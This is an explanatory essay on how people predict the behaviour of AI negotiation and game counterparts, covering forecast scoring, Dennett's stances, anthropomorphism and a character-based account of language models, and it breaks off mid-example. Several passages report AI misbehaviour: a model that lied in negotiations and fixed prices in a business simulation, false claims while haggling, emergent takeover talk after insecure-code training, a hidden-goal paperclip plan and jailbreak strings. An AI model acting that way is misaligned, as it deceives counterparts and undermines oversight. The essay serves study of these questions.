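# How people build mental models of an opaque AI adversary or counterpart

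## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

People form mental models of AI systems to predict what a system will do next and plan around it. This is harder when the AI is a counterpart or opponent in a bargain, game or conflict, because the person can then neither look inside the system nor give it orders. Researchers in human-computer interaction, economics, negotiation and military studies have looked at how people predict the behavior of such systems and how often they get it right. In much of this work, they try to determine which explanations of an AI, and which kinds of experience with it, make predictions more accurate, and which mostly make people more confident in their predictions.

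In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students in the last lecture of a negotiation course at an American business school each sold a small property to an AI buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5. They negotiated only over price, in up to six rounds of typed messages. Each student had private instructions and a lowest acceptable price, but couldn't see the buyer's instructions or its highest acceptable price. In 41 of the 89 sessions, GPT-5 also used two extra modules. One kept notes on the student's apparent priorities and limits, and the other drafted a plan before each message. The buyer's limit was $200,000 above the student's. In a balanced set of 68 completed deals, students kept an average of 39.7% of that gap.

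In each round of this sale, the student has to predict whether the buyer, GPT-5, will raise its offer, repeat it or walk away if the student refuses. GPT-5's messages are the only evidence. Walmart's suppliers face a similar problem. *Negotiating with a robot*, an article from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes how Walmart gives its budgets and needs to a chatbot made by Pactum AI, and the chatbot then bargains with human suppliers over things like office supplies and shopping carts. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, a trade-press article from July 2026, AI agents already close deals at scale while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

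An *opaque counterpart* is an AI system that a person must deal with but can neither inspect nor control. The student can influence the AI buyer, since GPT-5 responds to whatever the student types, but cannot set its ceiling or read its plan. An *adversary* is a counterpart whose aims oppose the person's. The buyer in the property sale is an adversary because every dollar it saves is a dollar the student loses. In another exercise from the same study, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with seven issues, some of which allowed trades that benefited both sides. The AI was an adversary on salary but closer to a partner on some of the other issues.

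A *mental model* is a person's working picture of a system, used to predict what it will do. Researchers borrowed the term from cognitive psychology and have used it loosely since. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that studies measure mental models with interviews, drawings, card sorting, thinking aloud and prediction tests, and that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. For someone facing a counterpart, the prediction test matters most. The paper also gives an example of the harm a wrong model can do. A programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list may send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

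Mental models of an AI often contain an *intention*, meaning an aim that a person attributes to the system in order to predict its actions. A student who thinks GPT-5 "wants to close the deal today" has attributed an intention without claiming that GPT-5 is conscious or feels any urgency. The attribution is worth keeping only if it improves the student's forecasts, which it sometimes does. *Predicting the Machine* describes experiments with a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. People's forecasts had larger errors for AI players than for human players. In a second experiment, with 314 participants, describing the AI as intentional rather than mechanical cut the errors substantially.

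### What a system does and how it works

A *functional* mental model covers what a system does and how to use it. A *structural* model also covers how the system works. A functional model of the AI buyer might be that it opens low, moves in small steps and slows down near its limit. A structural model might include the planning module, whose instructions call for anchoring in the early rounds, which means opening with a figure intended to pull the whole negotiation towards it. A student who knew this would infer less about the buyer's limit from a low first offer, because the offer would reflect the plan at least as much as the limit.

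Structural knowledge helps people oversee a system in some settings but not in others. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) notes that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who know only the buttons. In the paper's own experiment, 48 people had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with an AI writing assistant. Half first watched a four-minute video on using the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the software generates and filters its suggestions. The researchers had set up the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a language mistake. The second group did better on questions about the mechanism and found the assistant easier to use, but they also accepted more faulty suggestions per word and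 handed in letters with more errors.

This is one small study of oversight, and it did not ask participants to forecast anything. A pilot with eight people pointed the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted in the structural group and 22% in the functional group. In the main study, the letters did not differ detectably in relevance, flow or tone. Still, the result is less odd than it looks, because knowing how suggestions get to the screen has little bearing on whether a given suggestion contains a misspelling. Structural knowledge probably helps a forecast when it concerns the part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Otherwise, it may add little except a sense of being well informed.

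The mechanism in GPT-5 and similar systems is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge amount of text. It builds a reply piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next given everything it has received. This includes the operator's standing instructions and the conversation so far (the *context*), so a change in either can change the reply. A new version of the model has different internal numbers and may respond differently to the same text.

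These effects can be large. Zhu and colleagues used a second AI, which could see both sides' instructions, to count each model's false factual claims. OpenAI's o4-mini made 6.4 per hundred messages in negotiations with several issues and 46.8 per hundred when haggling over a contractor's price. The judge is imperfect, but a gap that large is hard to explain by judging error alone. Anyone who had learned the model's habits in talks about job offers would have badly mispredicted its behaviour in talks about a contractor's price. The extra modules also changed behaviour. In negotiations with several issues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80.0% of the time without them and 56.8% with them. Five of the thirteen models in the study ran under undated names, so the provider could change the version behind the name.

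*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) also warns that people's mental models may not distinguish between the underlying model, the adapted version of it and the application a company has built around it. A supplier who claims to know how a chatbot bargains may know only how it bargains for one retailer under this year's instructions.

### Actions, aims and abilities

People predict an AI counterpart's actions ("the buyer will raise its offer"), aims ("the buyer is trying to close at any price below its ceiling") and abilities ("the buyer can tell when no deal is possible"). Only actions appear in a transcript, so aims and abilities have to be inferred, and several inferences usually fit the same behaviour.

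A seller who keeps refusing higher bids may be holding out for more money, or may want something money can't buy. Zhu and colleagues wrote a scenario of the second kind, in which the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to use it and the seller insists on preserving its current use. A buyer who thought this seller wanted more money would keep raising the bid and being refused. Either aim would lead to the same refusals for a while, but the two would lead to different responses to an offer to preserve the site, so the response to that offer is the action to forecast.

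The same scenario tests the ability to recognise that no agreement is possible. The researchers had 232 models play both sides of it six times each. 149 models walked away every time, and the other 83 failed to do so at least once. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has this ability. A forecast about ability needs a rate over many cases and some idea of how hard each case is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) treats a person's picture of an AI as having two parts, how capable the person thinks the AI is and how hard they think a given problem is for it.

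People are not very good at predicting whether an AI will succeed at a task. Kandul et al. (2023) asked participants to guess whether a spaceship in the computer game Lunar Lander, flown by either an AI or a human, would land successfully. Participants predicted the AI's success less well than the humans'. This result concerns predictions of ability in one game, and it does not show how well the same people would have predicted an action, such as the AI's next manoeuvre.

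### Writing a forecast that can turn out wrong

The student selling the property could predict, "If I refuse this offer and repeat my price, there is a 70% chance that the buyer's next message will contain a higher offer." That prediction can be scored, unlike the natural thought "It will probably come up a bit." Turning the vague thought into a scorable prediction takes a few steps, and all but the last come before the buyer replies.

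1. Name the action, in terms that would let two strangers reading the transcript agree on whether it happened. "A higher offer" passes. "A more flexible attitude" does not.
2. State the conditions, including the forecaster's own move. If the student loses nerve and drops the price instead, the forecast is void and does not count either way.
3. Set a time: the next message, the end of round six, Friday noon.
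4. Give a probability.
5. Choose a baseline rule and write down what it predicts for the same case.
6. Record the outcome, whatever it is, and keep the misses.

A *baseline rule* is a simple prediction rule that a mental model must outperform to be useful. A common choice is "It will do what it did last time." If the buyer has raised its offer after each of three refusals, that rule predicts a fourth raise. A student who predicts the same raise from an elaborate theory of GPT-5's bargaining style has not yet improved on the rule. The theory starts to add something when its prediction differs from the rule's and is correct, for instance when it identifies the round in which the raises stop.

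Simple rules can predict a model's answers surprisingly well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people predicted a model's answer to a yes/no question after seeing its answer to a related one. When the two questions were nearly the same, many participants succeeded just by assuming that the answer would not change. Without a baseline, this success is easy to mistake for insight into the model.

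### Forward and counterfactual tests

*Simulation accuracy* is the share of cases in which a person correctly predicts the AI's output, whether or not that output is right. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the kind of question Hong and Roth used. Only people who predicted "yes" get the point, even though the right answer is "no".

In a *forward test*, a person sees some of the system's past behaviour and then predicts its output for a new case. In a *counterfactual test*, the person sees one input and the resulting output, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In the property sale, a forward question is what the buyer will do in round four, given rounds one to three. A counterfactual question is whether the buyer's first offer would have been different if the student had opened $20,000 lower.

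In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 undergraduates to find out whether explanations of an AI help people predict its outputs. The systems were small by today's standards. Some classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. For the forward test, participants studied 16 examples along with the system's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples again with explanations attached and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they also made predictions first without explanations and then with them.

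At least two details of this design are easy to get wrong. First, participants need to make a round of predictions without explanations, because a score of 70% after reading an explanation means little without the earlier score for comparison. Second, the explained examples need to be kept separate from the test cases. Some explanation methods display the system's output, or something close to it, so a participant who reads the explanation of a test case is copying the answer.

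Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases between ones the system had got right and ones it had got wrong. Without that balance, if a system is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject but not the system can reach a simulation accuracy of 90% by always predicting the correct answer. In a balanced yes/no test, this baseline rule scores only 50%, the same as guessing. Before seeing any explanations, participants answered 69.7% of the forward questions and 63.1% of the counterfactual ones correctly, with margins of error of six to eight points, which suggests they had learned something about the systems from examples alone, but not much.

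Outside the laboratory, forward tests are easier to run than counterfactual ones. Anyone can run a forward test on a counterpart by writing down a forecast and waiting. Scoring a counterfactual forecast requires running the system again with the changed input, which the student in the property sale could not do with only one deal. A supplier who deals with the same chatbot every quarter can come closer to a counterfactual test by varying one thing at a time, provided the operator has not changed the instructions or the version in between. Language models can also give different replies to the same input, so even a proper rerun yields only one sample of what the system might have done.

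### The Brier score

Simulation accuracy ignores confidence. A forecaster who says 51% and one who says 99% get the same credit for a hit and the same blame for a miss, although the second would have staked far more on the forecast. The *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, takes the stated probabilities into account. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

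where pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever happens. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive: a miss at 60% costs 0.36 and a miss at 90% costs 0.81.

An invented example shows why this matters for research on explanations. Somebody makes 100 yes/no forecasts about an AI, each with 65% confidence in the chosen answer, and gets 61 right. A correct forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 and a wrong one scores (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225, so the average score is 0.61 × 0.1225 + 0.39 × 0.4225, or about 0.24. The forecaster then reads an explanation of the AI's decisions and makes 100 more forecasts on comparable cases, now with 85% confidence, and gets 63 right. A correct forecast now scores 0.0225 and a wrong one 0.7225, for an average of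 about 0.28. The forecasts are more accurate than before, but their score is worse, and worse even than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

| Forecaster (invented figures) | Right out of 100 | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 61 | 65% | 0.24 |
| After the explanation | 63 | 85% | 0.28 |
| After the explanation, with confidence to match | 63 | 63% | 0.23 |
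| Baseline rule, "same answer as last time" | 66 | 66% | 0.22 |
| No knowledge at all | about 50 | 50% | 0.25 |

If the stated confidence c is the same every time and the forecaster is right in a share a of the cases, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) + (c − a)². When a is above one half, as here, the first term shrinks as the forecaster is right more often. The second term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it measures *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. In the example, the explanation made the score worse because it lowered the first term only from 0.238 to 0.233 and raised the second from 0.002 to 0.048. At 85% confidence, the forecaster would have needed 69 correct forecasts to match the old score. The two extra hits in 100 could easily be luck, but a rise of twenty points in confidence would not happen by chance.

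Under the same formula, overstating confidence worsens the score. For any hit rate, the score is best when c equals a, so forecasters who want a good score should state what they actually believe.

The baseline row assumes that the AI repeated its previous answer in 66 of the 100 cases, and that its earlier record suggested about that rate. The forecaster scores worse than this baseline both before and after the explanation. A Brier score of 0.24 might be excellent for an erratic counterpart and poor for one that rarely varies, so comparing a score with a baseline on the same cases is more informative than the score alone.

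The example has a real parallel in Hong and Roth's study with 28 participants, where a model's explanations of its own answers raised confidence much more than accuracy.

### Winning, trust and the feeling of understanding

Scoring predictions is tedious, and people dealing with an AI usually judge their understanding of it in other ways. The most tempting measure is the result they get, but it reveals little about how well they predicted the AI. In the property sale, students averaged $79,449 above their lowest acceptable price. That could look like a good result to them, because the buyer's ceiling was private and they could not see that GPT-5 had kept $120,551. Knowing the true split would not have helped much, since a student could predict every refusal correctly and still do badly because the buyer would not budge, or do well because a false belief about the buyer happened to lead to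 the right move. In the job negotiation, students took 53.8% of the joint gains against GPT-5, a much better result than in the property sale, but it was a different game and they had just been coached for it. The session logs contain transcripts and deal terms but no forecasts, so nobody can tell whether the students also predicted GPT-5 any better.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and a person can predict a system well without trusting it. A seller who expects an AI buyer to claim a tight budget in every negotiation, whether or not it has one, has a useful mental model of the buyer but doesn't trust it. People can also trust a system without predicting it well. Rismani and colleagues suggest that overtrust may explain why the people who knew more about the writing assistant let more of its mistakes through.

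The feeling of understanding is probably the hardest of these to set aside, because it feels the same whether the mental model is good or bad. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the system's behaviour. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated but produced no clear improvement in prediction. People's judgments of their own predictive skill are not much more reliable. Participants in the study by Kandul et al. at times overestimated how well they could predict the landings, and they underestimated how much harder the AI was to predict than the human pilots.

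## Choosing a first assumption about the AI

Before the first message arrives, the student in the property sale has seen nothing of how GPT-5 bargains. The student must therefore base any forecast on a mental model borrowed from something more familiar, such as other people, good play in a game, or other software. The student can correct this model later, but the sale lasts only six rounds, which leaves little time to do so.

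The usual way of sorting these options comes from a philosophy paper, *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which describes three stances a player can take to predict a chess computer's next move. A player taking the *physical stance* works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Nobody can do this for a whole chess program, so people mostly save it for breakdowns, such as when the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. A player taking the *design stance* relies on knowing how the program works and assumes that every part will do its job. A player taking the *intentional stance* treats the machine as having goals and information, and predicts the move that is most rational given both.

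Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent's best hope was to work out what a good move would be and expect the computer to make it. The player can do this without deciding whether the computer really has beliefs, since someone who speaks only of its "information store" will make the same predictions. Dennett considers the choice of stance practical, and people can switch at will. They can also refuse on principle to treat the computer as rational, but he expects them to lose if they do.

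The intentional stance assumes less than treating the AI as a person does. Dennett applied it to imaginary creatures on another planet and called the result "conceptually innocent" anthropomorphising, because it borrows only rationality, perception and action from human life. Treating the AI as a person also means assuming it has traits such as pride, boredom and a sense of fairness. A forecaster can start by treating the AI as a person, as a rational optimiser (the intentional stance) or as a machine with a known design (the design stance). The physical stance is useful mainly for predicting when a server failure will prevent a reply.

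### One offer, three forecasts

In a hypothetical sale, a seller wants $500,000 for a small property. An AI buyer has offered $410,000, $420,000, $430,000 and $440,000, and the seller has refused each offer without lowering the price. The seller now writes that $500,000 is final. The buyer has one message left, in which it can accept, make a last offer or walk away.

| Starting assumption | Reasoning | Most likely last message |
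|---|---|---|
| A person | The buyer has given ground three times and the seller never has, which most people would resent | Repeats $440,000 or walks away |
| A rational optimiser | Any price below the buyer's ceiling is better than no deal | Accepts $500,000, if the ceiling is higher and the buyer takes the price to be final |
| A machine with a known design | The software adds $10,000 after every refusal | Offers $450,000 |

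The optimiser forecast depends on the buyer's ceiling and on whether the buyer takes the price to be final, and the seller can't see either. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 70% chance that the ceiling is above $500,000 and, if it is, an 80% chance that the buyer takes the price to be final. The forecast chance of acceptance is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If the buyer treats the price as a bluff, its rational move is to offer the least it expects the seller to accept, which could as easily be $450,000 as $480,000.

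Dennett called predictions of this kind "very precarious". They fail if the forecaster is wrong about the system's goals or information, or if no single move is clearly best. They also fail if the forecaster is worse than the machine at finding the best move. A mediocre chess player can be right that the computer will play the best move and still not know which move that is.

The design forecast is more precise, but in this example the seller has only guessed the design from three equal steps. The forecast is therefore the same as the baseline rule that the buyer will do what it did last time, and a correct prediction wouldn't show that the seller understands the design. To do better, the seller would need information that the offers don't show, such as an operator's instruction to make a large jump in the final round, and people facing an opaque counterpart rarely have it.

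### Why people reach for a human model

Most people tend to start with the human model rather than weigh up three stances, and it takes very little to trigger it. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, 30 people watched a film of geometric shapes moving around a screen, and all but one described it as a human drama. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) describes this study and many later ones, and argues that people see minds in things when particular circumstances push them to.

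Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three such circumstances, and psychologists now call their account the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism:

- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what a person knows about humans, when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in question. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a robot's human shape, voice, gestures and apparent membership of the observer's own group can all bring it to mind.
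- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to explain, predict and deal effectively with whatever one is facing.
- *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives the example of an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, which lonelier people humanised more.

An AI buyer triggers at least the first two, because it writes fluent sentences in the first person and the student could gain or lose money depending on its next move. The wish for company probably matters less in a property sale than in months of conversation with a companion app.

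Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor in a group of studies published in 2010. In one, they asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought of those computers as having minds. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation, and people who already think of a computer as moody may remember its faults better. Three further studies give stronger evidence. Participants evaluated predictable and unpredictable gadgets and robots, and in all three studies they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain regions that people use to think about other minds were also more active when participants evaluated unpredictable devices.

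In another of the studies, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them, chosen at random, to predict what it would do. The paid participants rated the robot as more human-like than the others did. This is the clearest evidence for the theory, because random assignment ties the higher ratings to the wish to predict rather than just to some oddity in the robot.

In an experiment by Morewedge (2009), which Waytz also describes, people played a series of money games with an unknown partner, a situation closer to dealing with an adversary. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that their partner was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. So a seller who feels that the AI buyer is "doing this on purpose" may be reacting more to the size of the offer than to anything distinctive in the buyer's behaviour.

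Waytz and colleagues tested whether people feel better able to understand and predict things they describe in human terms. Participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these in human terms and the other two objectively, then rated how well they understood each one and how well they felt they could predict it. They gave higher ratings on both measures to the two they had described in human terms. These ratings measured only how participants felt, not whether they could predict better. Waytz acknowledged that nobody could yet tell whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or an illusion of control, and suggested testing whether people who anthropomorphise a chess computer beat it more often.

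There is some reason to suspect that seeing a mind in something gives people only an illusion of understanding it. When researchers described the stock market in human terms, people became more inclined to think that its current trend would continue, even though the description contained no extra information about prices. The studies also suggest that unpredictable things prompt people to see a mind in them, and that seeing a mind makes those things seem more predictable. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes this relationship as potentially running in both directions. If so, the feeling of understanding may grow fastest with the least predictable systems, where it is least justified.

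### The case for treating a language model as a character

The human model has nothing human to describe in an alarm clock, but it might in a language model, which learned from text that people wrote. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest recent argument for taking this seriously. It starts from the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is about people, so predicting it well requires some representation of what people want and believe. In the paper's example story, Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A Claude model at this stage of training continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference.

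Developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and a helpful "Assistant". Marks and colleagues think this second phase mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already portray. If so, a user can predict the Assistant roughly as a reader predicts a character in a novel, without assuming that the underlying software wants anything. The paper credits several earlier writers with the idea, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

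The best evidence for thinking about an AI in terms of character comes from experiments in which training had unexpected side effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. This is hard to explain if training only instils narrow habits, but it makes more sense if one asks what sort of person would slip security holes into a stranger's program. When the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, the wider change in behaviour disappeared. This also fits, because someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. A forecaster who thought in terms of character could have predicted both results, although the first surprised the field, and it is easier to explain behaviour by character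 afterwards than to predict it.

Researchers also found evidence inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. Turning one pattern of internal activity up or down strengthened or weakened this kind of misbehaviour, and the same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic has found similar patterns, which it calls *persona vectors*, for traits such as flattery.

Another of the paper's examples may be more useful to someone who has to bargain with an AI. In a simulation where it had to run a business and maximise profits, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A supplier who pictured a ruthless purchasing manager would have predicted this better than one who pictured a polite assistant. The forecaster has to ask which character the model is playing, and the operator's instructions can change that character.

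The character can also be non-human. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an opening thought about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a runaway AI's goal in stories about AI takeover. Someone who knew those stories might have guessed this goal, but knowing human colleagues would not have helped.

### Where the character breaks down

The strongest evidence against the human model is how unevenly language models perform. Marks and colleagues list mistakes that no human with comparable skills would make. Models that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Newer models may well get these questions right. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and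 then apologised and reversed itself.

They reply that a character can be only as capable as its author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have got it wrong, and the mistake doesn't show that the author had stopped writing a character. Similarly, the language model may be "trying" to portray a knowledgeable Assistant and failing. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to a forecaster, who has to predict the output whether an error comes from the character or from the model's limits. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal. To forecast from character, a person also needs a separate estimate of how well the model can do the task.

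A second problem is that small changes in wording can change how a model behaves. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It is hard to imagine such a string persuading a person. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to changing a character's behaviour by getting the story's author drunk. The comparison is reasonable, but it can't be used to predict which strings will work. Ordinary conversation can have milder effects. In one study, emotional exchanges pushed models away from their usual Assistant-like behaviour. The results in *PieArena* fit this pattern, since o4-mini made false claims about seven times as often in one kind of negotiation as in another.

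Some of this may come from how companies build the character. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, argues that the major labs other than Anthropic have put almost no effort into making the Assistant coherent. According to the post, they wanted it to be cheerful, truthful and safe for the company's reputation, and left the model to infer what kind of person would be like that. If so, a forecaster who looks for a stable personality behind the replies may be looking for one that the company never designed.

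Human-sounding text also reveals little about what produced it. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. A person in the same role might say these things, and the model has learned to produce similar text. If an AI buyer writes, "My manager would never let me go higher", the seller learns little about the buyer's spending limit, because the buyer could plausibly write this with either $5,000 or $200,000 left to spend.

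There is also a more basic dispute about whether the language model has aims of its own behind the character it plays. On one view, the model is like an alien that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On another, it is more like a simulation engine, with no aims beyond producing plausible behaviour for the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If the alien view were right, even a long record of behaviour in character would be weak evidence of how the model would act when its hidden aims mattered.

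Someone predicting what a language model will be willing to say and do is probably better off first assuming that it will act like a character than like a machine or a perfect optimiser. But this assumption is a poor guide to what the model will get right. In the invented sale, the seller might use it to predict whether the buyer will bluff, but not whether the buyer will add up the closing costs correctly.

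### Human-like wording, trust and forecasts

Companies can encourage people to model an AI as human through the way they design it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) uses *anthropomorphism* for the human-like qualities that users perceive and *anthropomimesis* for the human-like features that developers build in. The distinction helps anyone predicting an AI's behavior, because a warm voice or a first name is evidence of a developer's choices, but much weaker evidence of how the system will act.

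Writers on AI often worry that human-like descriptions mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version described models that "think" and "make decisions", and the other described "mechanisms" and "patterns". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when an AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The wording had little or no effect on their answers. The remaining 97 participants read articles warning of disaster, and their views shifted substantially, which shows that the survey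 could detect a change.

This is decent evidence that reading one article with a few "thinks" and "decides" in it does little harm. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of such language have an effect. They also asked for opinions about AI in general, and a person's view on whether AI will replace teachers is weak evidence of how well they would forecast an AI's next offer.

More direct claims about an AI's nature seem to matter more. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Sentience Institute's *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* compared descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient led people to attribute more mind to it, including more capacity for both thought and emotion, and had a larger effect than calling it autonomous. A seller who believes that an AI buyer has feelings might expect it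 to take offence at a counteroffer, though the experiments did not involve bargaining.

In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) used experiments with robots to study the hidden drawbacks people imagine behind an offer that seems too good. They concluded that people use the intentional stance to explain a robot's behaviour, especially when it breaks a social norm. If this also applies to software, an AI buyer that opens with a very generous offer could make a seller look for a hidden drawback, even if the offer came from a badly set parameter.

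Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports on an experiment at Drexel University with the Pepper robot. A robot's gaze, gestures and conversational feedback can raise people's expectations of its social competence, which its mistakes then violate. The participants were all young men, and a researcher controlled the robot, so the result is suggestive at best.

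An older driving experiment shows why such results need careful interpretation. Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists behind the three-factor theory, described it in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*. The researchers gave a car a female voice, the name Iris and spoken instructions that suggested foresight. Drivers trusted this version the most, had lower heart rates and blamed their car less when another vehicle caused an accident. These measures are useful, but all three could improve without drivers becoming any better at predicting when Iris will brake.

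*Predicting the Machine*, the common-pot experiment described earlier, did measure forecasting errors, and describing the AI players as intentional reduced them. This is evidence for the intentional stance. It supports the human model less clearly, because people can credit an AI with an aim without crediting it with feelings. A description can also reduce errors just by pushing everyone's forecasts up or down, in a direction that happens to suit the AI in that game. The same description might make forecasts worse for an AI that plays differently.

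### Signs that the first assumption is failing

People are slow to stop assuming that a counterpart is rational. Dennett noticed that when a prediction fails, they first adjust what they think the other party knows (it must not have heard) or wants. Only later do they question whether it is rational, and in extreme cases they stop reasoning about beliefs and goals and rely on the response patterns they have observed. This order usually makes sense with human beings, but with an AI it can keep people assuming rationality long after they should have stopped, because they can always attribute another belief or goal to it. A seller might explain an AI buyer's refusal by supposing that it thought the seller was bluffing, then that it wanted to look tough, then that it had another property in mind.

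Making a new excuse for a mental model after every wrong prediction is a warning sign. People can reasonably adjust the model, but they should check that the new version predicts the next case before accepting its explanation of the last one. If the seller now believes that the buyer wants to look tough, that belief should imply something about the buyer's next message that the old belief did not.

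A mental model is also doubtful if it keeps predicting less accurately than the baseline rule, however good its explanations sound, or if its errors depend on wording. If the seller makes the same offer in different words and gets a very different answer, neither a steady personality nor a consistent optimiser explains the change well, though a single odd reply could be chance. Contradictions within one message, or a blunder on an easy step right after success on a hard one, count against the human model in particular.

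The feeling of facing a wilful opponent deserves some suspicion. The studies of gadgets and money games suggest that it grows when a system is erratic or the person is losing, and neither means that the person's forecasts are improving. A forecaster can check by writing down the reactions they would expect only from a person and comparing them with what the system does. Suppose a seller predicts resentment after a blunt refusal, gratitude after a concession and impatience near the deadline, but the buyer adds $10,000 each time. The seller then has good reason to stop predicting emotional reactions and predict another $10,000 increase.

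## Inferring an AI's intentions in games and negotiations

Whatever people first assume about an AI counterpart, they soon have its moves as evidence. They infer an aim from those moves, such as closing quickly or holding out for more, and use it to predict the next move. Researchers have studied this with simple games in which they control the payoffs. In some of these studies they also ask players what they expect, which matters because a player's choice is often a poor guide to what the player believes about the AI.

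### Guessing a number against two chatbots

In one such game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, and two-thirds of that is about 33. If the others work this out and pick 33, the best pick is about 22, and so on down to zero. Zero is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by switching alone. Most people take only a few steps of this reasoning and stop well above zero. A very low pick therefore suggests that a player expects opponents to reason further than most people do.

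In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students knew which opponents they faced. Their average pick was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots, and the share who picked zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Half of the students picked lower numbers against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while more than a third picked higher ones, by about 7.

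Eleven students picked zero against the chatbots. Six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero. Four expected cooperation, because all three players would tie and share the prize if they all picked zero. This reason is odd, since they would also tie if they all picked any other number.

Both chatbots picked 50. Claude 2 worked out that the target could not be much above 67, then settled on 50 as a balance between too high and too low. ChatGPT described its approach as rational but misidentified the game as the "centipede game". The students who did best on the researchers' tests of strategic reasoning seem to have been the most likely to pick zero, though the evidence for this is weak. If so, they misjudged these two opponents more than the other students did.

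Winning or losing could not have revealed the mistake. If both chatbots pick 50 and the student picks x, then

target = (2/3) × (50 + 50 + x)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9

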